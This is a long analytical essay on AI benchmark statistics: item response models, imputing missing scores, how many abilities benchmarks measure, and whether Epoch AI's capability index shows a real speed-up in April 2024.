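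If half of all comparable AI systems could solve a task, the pass rate measured with 14 test-takers would typically be off by 13 points. With 1,000 test-takers, it would be off by less than two. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because each one has its own difficulty and slope to estimate. Asking the same model again doesn't help much either, because repeated answers reduce noise but add no independent test-takers (Takayama and Shimizu 2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*). Many models are also closely related. Krumdick and colleagues note that most of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard derive from a small set of base models.

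Jiang and colleagues also argue that AI capabilities may not follow the bell curve that many standard fits assume. They may be skewed or clustered, for example when a table has many old and new models but few with capabilities in between. Suppose the old models have a capability of 0 and the new ones 4, and every old model gets a question with a slope of 5 wrong while every new one gets it right. A difficulty of 1 and a difficulty of 3 both fit these answers almost perfectly. If the missing score belongs to a model with a capability of 2, the first difficulty gives it a 99% chance of a right answer and the second a 1% chance.

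To test how much this matters, Jiang and colleagues took question values and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. From these they simulated tables of answers under three common item response models, so they knew the true values. They then tried four kinds of estimation tool in 18,000 different conditions:

- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the question values by averaging over an assumed spread of capabilities, usually a bell curve. According to *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020), users then need a separate fit to estimate each test-taker's capability.
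- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible combinations of values, as the Bayesian version of Epoch's index does.
- Variational inference replaces that slow search with a simpler approximate distribution.
- A pseudo-Siamese network is a neural network with one branch for models and another for questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, partly because capabilities do not always follow a bell curve.

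The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle the size gave unreliable question values and rankings when there were few models or when capabilities didn't follow a bell curve. AI benchmarks often have many questions but few models, so both problems can occur at once.

The simulated answers came from item response models, so the fitted curves had a suitable shape. Real answers may also depend on leaked questions or ambiguous wording, which the curves don't account for. Any resulting problems would add to those Jiang and colleagues found.

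Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same instability in real data. They split their models in half, fitted each half separately and picked the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in the first half. In the second half, those questions kept only 28% of their slope on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Choosing the steepest of several hundred noisy slopes favours questions that looked steep by luck.

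### What can be rescued

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues partly remedied this by adding priors that pull extreme slopes and difficulties towards typical values. The share of the slope that remained rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. A quarter to a third of the apparent advantage was still due to chance, but their short tests did beat random questions on models that hadn't been used to choose the questions.

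The results of Krumdick and colleagues, published three months before the criticism, support the same conclusion. With 55 models and more than 100,000 questions, the estimates for individual questions must have been noisy, but the predicted task scores were fairly accurate. Both can be true because independent errors partly cancel when averaged. If such errors typically put the predicted chance of a correct answer off by 20 points on each question, the average over 128 questions will typically be off by less than two points. But errors in the same direction don't cancel. If the gap between old and new models makes all the questions of medium difficulty look too easy, every model in that gap will get too high a score.

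The criticism therefore applies most strongly to claims about single questions and about the order of closely matched models, and less to estimates of a whole task's score. An evaluator can check those estimates by hiding known scores and predicting them, as Krumdick and colleagues did. For backfilling, it would be better to hide the scores of the oldest models than those of ten random models.

Takayama and Shimizu, who cite the criticism, use the probability a model gives to the right option on a multiple-choice question. If two models both pick the right option, one with a probability of 95% and the other 40%, a right-or-wrong table records both as 1. Their method enters 0.95 and 0.40 in the same item response formula, alongside 1s and 0s from models that don't reveal probabilities. In their simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the estimated question values more efficiently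 than adding models with only right or wrong answers. Adding noisier right-or-wrong answers to an already precise set could make the estimates worse.

This works only if stated probabilities and right-or-wrong answers measure the same thing. Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong answers from HELM on the MMLU exam questions, and found that estimated capability differed systematically between the two testing procedures. The method is also hard to use on many of the newest models, because some companies hide the probabilities and a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps has no direct probability for its final answer.

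A plain average is also hard to beat when no scores are missing. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) reports that average benchmark scores ranked models slightly better on hidden questions than its own item response method did. Item response models did better in the simulations in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* because the AI models there had answered different questions of unequal difficulty.

### How many abilities the answers reveal

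Answers to single questions can also show whether one number is enough to describe a model. Ai2's BenchMIRT analysis covers 100 models with public weights, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Ai2 did not specify what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis produced the same two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, each time Ai2 ran it.

The benchmarks' labels did not always match their correlations. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and rewards a model for not having it, so its correlation with general reasoning was −0.89. A fit that allows only positive slopes would wrongly predict that stronger models score higher on WMDP.

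Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied only safety, using eight benchmarks and 192 models. Of these models, 134 had complete enough results for this analysis. They found three dimensions: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless requests, and averaging the two scores would hide this trade-off. The number of dimensions is uncertain, because a different version of the statistical test pointed to two.

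| Study | Models analysed | Benchmarks or datasets | Variation explained by one dimension | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 27 | almost 70% | 3 |
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 | not reported | 2 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 | 47% | 3 |

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Krumdick and colleagues analysed individual answers, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed one capability score per benchmark. The number of dimensions also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and Ai2 says a different mix could have produced different dimensions.

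Imputation depends less on how many questions a model has answered than on whether those questions involve the same abilities as the unanswered ones. Mathematics answers help a lot in predicting a missing score on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark that had a correlation of 0.97 with general reasoning, but very little in predicting how the same model would respond to requests for help with a crime.

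BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of hidden answers, compared with 70% for a baseline that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. Ai2 trained it only on models released by March 2025, so its accuracy on newer models is unknown. This matters less for backfilling, where the models to be tested are old.

### Answers that nobody publishes

All of these methods need answers to individual questions, but Helm and colleagues note that most large public leaderboards publish only scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should have to release the answers in a standard format. Until they do, researchers mostly have to run the models themselves, as Krumdick and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did.

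Answers to individual questions are hardest to get for closed models. Developers usually announce a percentage, and once they withdraw a model, nobody outside can recover the answers behind it. The developer may have saved the answers but has little reason to release them, since they would expose the model's mistakes and, with private benchmarks, the questions too. Ai2 avoided this problem because all 100 of its models have public weights.

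Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected evaluations for their study through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models, but their data still had gaps. Of the 192 models, 23 lacked results on at least one benchmark, including three of the six Claude models. The researchers excluded another 35 from the analysis of dimensions because the automatic judge had failed to mark at least one answer.

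An evaluator who uses such a service to reach an old model also has to make sure it is still the same model, and saved answers help with this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked 16 of the services' models 500 questions again and compared the new answers with the old ones. The comparison correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. But this check requires someone to have saved the answers while the model was still available.

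Many tests don't score answers as just right or wrong. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* that most item response methods for language models can't directly use partial credit or other continuous scores. For agents, each row of the table describes a model together with its scaffold, so saved answers from an old model with an old scaffold are weak evidence of what that model could do with a modern scaffold.

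## The speed-up of April 2024 and how gaps bend a trend line

Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to check whether AI had begun to improve faster. They took the models that had the highest score at release and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit put the break in April 2024. The frontier score rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 units a year after it, 1.95 times as fast.

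Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeats the analysis on the Capabilities Index with data up to December 2025. It puts the break at 8 April 2024. The index grew 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, an increase of about 85%, although the paper's headline figure is 90%. The two analyses share a method and most of their scores, so their agreement doesn't rule out a flaw in the score table.

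### How gaps can create a bend

In the worked example with benchmarks A and B, three models came out a year apart with capabilities of 0, 2 and 4. Capability grew by a steady 2 units a year, so any bend in the trend would be an error.

If a benchmark starts late, an analyst who works with raw scores can see an apparent speed-up. On benchmark B, the linking model scored 27% and the new model 73%, a rise of 46 points a year. With the old model's imputed 5% included, a line through all three scores rises by 34 points a year. The score rises by 22 points in the first year and 46 in the second, which looks like a speed-up, because the curve relating capability to score is S-shaped. Converting scores to capabilities removes the bend, but only if the curve and its slope are right.

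A table that starts too late also creates false records. Meta's LLaMA-65B, released in February 2023, has an index value of 109.7. In a table that starts in January 2023, it appears to be the best model up to that point, although GPT-3.5 had reached 118.6 a year earlier. GPT-4 followed less than three weeks later with 126.2, so a trend line that includes LLaMA would begin with a jump of 16.5 points. Epoch AI avoids this in its latest analysis by starting the trend at GPT-4.

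A weak link can bend the trend even on the capability scale. If a poor prompt lowered the linking model's score on B from 27% to 12%, B's difficulty would come out at 4 instead of 3, and the new model's capability at 5 instead of 4. Growth would then appear to rise from 2 units in the first year to 3 in the second. A score that was too high would create a false slowdown. Adding a second linking model with a correct score would bring B's estimated difficulty to about 3.5, halving the error.

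The third cause is the choice of record holders. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, because luck partly determines which model ranks first. Suppose five equally capable models compete for the record. If each has four middling scores, the typical error in each estimate is 0.2 units, and the highest of the five will be about 0.23 units too high on average. With sixteen such scores each, the typical error is 0.1 units and the record is about 0.12 units too high on average.

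A constant error of this kind shifts the trend line without bending it. But if the early models have few scores and the later ones have many, the early records are inflated more and growth looks too small. In this example the shortfall is 0.11 units. Spread over one year, that is about a third of the growth Ho and colleagues measured before the break. More competition among later models similarly inflates the later records. With an error of 0.1 units, the highest estimate among two equal models is about 0.06 units too high, and among ten about 0.15.

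### Old benchmarks and new ones

The real score table is divided between older and newer benchmarks, much like the divide between benchmarks A and B. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 17 came out before 2024 and 22 between April 2024 and June 2025. Only one, GPQA Diamond, came out between November 2022 and March 2024. OSWorld, the first of the newer group, came out on 11 April 2024, three days after Epoch's estimated date for the speed-up.

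The match in dates may be a coincidence, and evaluators have since run some older models on the newer benchmarks. But the estimates for models from before the break depend more on the old group of benchmarks, and those for later models depend more on the new group. The link between the two groups depends on models tested on both.

The paper's appendix charts how many models each pair of benchmarks shares, with the benchmarks in order of release. For a bend in 2024, the important pairs are those that combine an old benchmark with a new one. If the 1,324 scores were spread at random over the 179 models and 38 benchmarks, any two benchmarks would share about seven models. Real scores cluster by age, so pairs from different periods probably share fewer. Some of the shared models will also score near the ceiling on the old test or near the floor on the new one, which makes them poor links between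 the two.

Independent errors in these several hundred pairs would mostly cancel out, but errors in the same direction would not. The likely overestimate of the newest benchmarks' difficulty is the same kind of error as recording 12% instead of 27%, and it would exaggerate growth after the seam.

Later data should reduce this problem, as stronger models get middling scores on the same benchmarks, so we can use it to check how far off the early estimates were. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, the first GPT-4 had an index value of 125.8 and o1 had 142.3. In the September 2026 data, after dozens more models had been released, the values were 126.2 and 142.7, so the gap was still 16.5 points. GPT-4's 90% interval narrowed from 115–133 to 121–130. The stable gap suggests that floor scores on new benchmarks were not the main cause of the bend, though the refit still used many of the same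 scores for both models.

### Six models before the break

Epoch AI fits its two trend lines to only 17 record holders. It lists every model's index value and release date, so readers can identify the 17 and reproduce the published growth rates. Six of the 17 came out before the break. Gopher, Google's GLaM, Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, and GPT-3.5 date from December 2021 to March 2022, GPT-4 from March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus from February 2024.

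The growth rate before the break therefore depends heavily on four old models with few scores. To include them, Epoch relaxed its entry rules for models from before 2023, and it warns that their values are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals reach 14 to 22 points below the central estimates and 4 to 17 points above. Refitting the two lines with the same models and the break fixed at 8 April 2024 shows how much this matters:

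| Values of the four oldest models | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Epoch estimated them | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 points higher | 6.1 | 15.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 points lower | 10.6 | 15.2 | 1.4 |
| At the lower ends of their intervals | 16.6 | 14.5 | 0.9 |
| Left out | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

Estimated growth after the break hardly changes from row to row, but growth before it is very uncertain. The fourth row is an extreme case, because it is unlikely that all four estimates are so far off while the others are right. But their errors could well be in the same direction, since all four models depend on the same old benchmarks. The last row is no more reliable, because its first trend line is fitted to only two models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

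Backfilling can't narrow this range much. Outsiders can't run Gopher, GLaM or Megatron-Turing NLG, so the index will only ever have the developers' original results.

Epoch resampled its models 2,000 times to see how much the result depends on which ones are in the data. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The earliest date is three days after the release of GPT-4 and more than a year before the headline date. The resampling appears to have taken each model's index value as given, so the true ranges are probably wider.

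The paper by Ho and colleagues shows the same sensitivity. When they added results from before 2023, average growth over the whole period fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. The speed-up shrank from 1.95 to about 1.7, and its date moved to the middle of 2024.

Another of the 17 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, has a problem with its date. The 2025 data list it once, with a release date of May 2024 and a value of 132.3. The 2026 data list a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The older table had apparently listed the May release with the later version's value, which put a record in the wrong month just after the break. With the May value corrected to 127.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro among the records and the ratio rises slightly, from 1.9 to 2.0, so this mistake didn't cause the bend.

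### Random dropping and false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on particular benchmarks by refitting 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full data, and 95% of the refits gave a rate between 0.43 and 0.64. The average pace therefore does not depend on any small group of benchmarks.

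But the published result covers growth over the whole period, and average growth can stay stable while the bend changes. If the growth rates before and after the break each shifted by 0.1 units in opposite directions, the average might not change, but the ratio between them could fall to 1.3 or rise to 3.1. Random dropping also keeps roughly the same mix of old and new benchmarks, so the transition between them remains in every refit. A more demanding test would remove whole groups, such as all the benchmarks from one year or the models that link the old tests to the new ones.

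Their simulations use artificial models with known capabilities to test how quickly the method detects a bend in the trend. When the artificial models' progress doubled in speed, the method typically detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

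When the artificial models improved at a constant rate, the method still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Ho and colleagues conclude that the method can flag a possible speed-up for further study but can't establish one. Epoch AI's public summary of the paper mentions the quick detection but not the false alarms.

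A false-alarm rate of 38% makes an alarm weak evidence. If a speed-up and steady growth seem equally likely beforehand, and the method never misses a real speed-up, an alarm raises the probability of a speed-up only from 50% to 72%. The real data also didn't trigger an alarm by the paper's standard, which requires a ratio of 2.

Epoch AI reports stronger evidence from comparing the two joined lines with a single straight one. It used two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The odds in favour of the two lines were about 13 to 1 with AIC and 6 to 1 with BIC. Both calculations treat the 17 index values as exact. They also count the date of the break as one extra parameter, although Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and kept the best. Such a search finds some bend in almost any noisy series, so the real odds are probably lower.

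The simulations may also be too favorable, because their gaps differ from real ones. They give each artificial model a random 25% of the benchmarks and discard scores below 5% or above 95%. In the paper's example of 30 benchmarks, this leaves at most seven or eight scores per model, close to the real average of 7.4. But real models are mostly evaluated on benchmarks from their own period, while artificial models can have scores on any benchmark that is neither far too easy nor far too hard for them.

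With a slope of 1, a score stays between 5% and 95% while the model is within 2.9 units of the benchmark's difficulty. At 0.55 units a year, that is more than five years in either direction. One artificial model can therefore link benchmarks of very different ages, which real models rarely do. The difficulty of the artificial benchmarks also rises steadily, whereas the real list has a long pause followed by a burst of new tests. A simulation with the real data's sparse links and uneven timing might produce more false alarms, but nobody has published one.

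### Whether newer tests stretch the scale

A speed-up on the index could also come from a change in what the benchmarks test. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis points out that reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the index shifted towards subjects in which the new models were unusually good, progress would look faster.

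Suppose models improve at constant rates, by one unit a year on general knowledge and two on reasoning. Old benchmarks test knowledge and new ones test reasoning. If enough models take both kinds, the fit can give the reasoning tests twice the slope of the knowledge tests, and the index keeps rising by one unit a year. If the fit gives them only 1.5 times the slope, the index will rise by 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3 units a year, once it depends on the new tests. The trend line then bends upward even though neither ability is improving faster.

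Lewis ran Epoch's code and found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards did have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. When he removed the fit's penalty on large values, which pulls slopes towards zero, they were about twice as steep. If the second figure is right and the index relies only on new tests after the break, the index overstates later growth by about a third, and correcting for this would lower the ratio from 1.95 to about 1.5. The penalty is small, though, and slopes estimated without it are noisier, so a few extreme values could have raised the average.

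Steeper slopes alone don't show that anything is wrong, since the newer benchmarks may have a narrower range of difficulty, which the index is designed to handle. Lewis acknowledges this and calls his analysis far from conclusive. He also suggests that the slopes of old, easy benchmarks may look shallow because most scores on them are near the ceiling. He didn't refit the index separately on early and late benchmarks because he expected the smaller samples to be too noisy to show anything.

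His broader objection is that the index has no natural unit. Epoch AI tells readers that a change in slope means faster or slower progress, but the spacing between models depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. If benchmarks follow different curves, the scores can still show which model is better, but not by how much, and a bend in the trend has no clear meaning. He is right in principle, but a different curve would have to shrink recent progress by almost half to remove the whole speed-up.

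### Reasoning models and other measures

The best evidence for a real change comes from models released at about the same time, since comparing them doesn't depend on the link between old and new benchmarks. In December 2024, OpenAI and Google released models six days apart. OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash set a record among models without that kind of reasoning. Epoch AI's index gives o1 142.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 135.2, a gap of 7.5 points, or roughly half a year of progress at the recent pace. Part of the gap may come from benchmarks that suit reasoning models.

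Reasoning models can't explain the date of the break, however, because the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out five months later, in September 2024. Epoch's latest analysis fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models, which rises by 14 points a year, and another to the rest, which rises by 6. But the second figure averages two very different periods. The best index value for a non-reasoning model rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to an updated GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 10 points in less than a year, to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

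The nearly flat year could be real, if other developers needed that long to catch up with GPT-4, or GPT-4's value could be too high. If that value were 120.8, the lower end of its interval, the same year would show a gain of 6.8 points. The break in April 2024 therefore depends partly on one model's estimate. Non-reasoning models improved faster after the break, and that faster growth began before reasoning models existed.

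METR's time horizons are a useful check because they don't depend on linking models. Epoch AI fitted two lines to them and found a 40% speed-up with a break in October 2024, which is smaller and later than the speed-up in the index. METR's own doubling times also shortened, by an amount that depends on the starting date and the task suite.

Lewis doubts that this is independent support, because METR's suite also combines different kinds of task. The easiest quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of longer tasks. If success on the longer tasks depends more sharply on ability, progress would seem to speed up once models had mastered the short ones.

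The seam may exaggerate growth up to GPT-4 or just after it, but it can't easily explain the April 2024 speed-up, which came more than a year later. In the METR results that Epoch lists, the first GPT-4 already had an average score of 36% in March 2023, well past the seam. The best score was still only 40% a year later, then rose to 48% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and to 56% with o1 in December.

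Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well eight kinds of curve predict later results. For each measure, Epoch fitted every curve to the early results, predicted the later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. It mainly compared predictions for the following six months. On the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysis supports a speed-up but not an exact growth rate.

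More frequent releases can make progress look faster, because a company that splits one improvement into ten releases adds ten points to a chart without making any more progress. Epoch also checked for this effect by repeating its analysis with only the main numbered releases of three developers, and with daily values that rise gradually between records. The conclusions held.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. It is also the only one of the four that does not join an old group of tests to a new one. Lewis sees this as consistent with his explanation. Epoch suggests instead that WeirdML showed no speed-up because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so a real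 break would be hard to detect. Epoch also cautions that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results, so progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much.

The faster pace has continued since then. The line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026 predicted an index value of about 165 for early September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it came out that month. That is 38 points above GPT-4 Turbo, released 2.4 years earlier in April 2024, or a gain of 16 points a year. At the earlier pace of 8.3 points a year, the frontier would have gained only 20. If steeper benchmarks inflated the rise by a third, as Lewis's slopes could imply, the real gain would be about 29 points, or 12 a year. That is still faster than 8.3, but if the four oldest models were as weak as their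 intervals allow, growth before the break would have been at least as fast.
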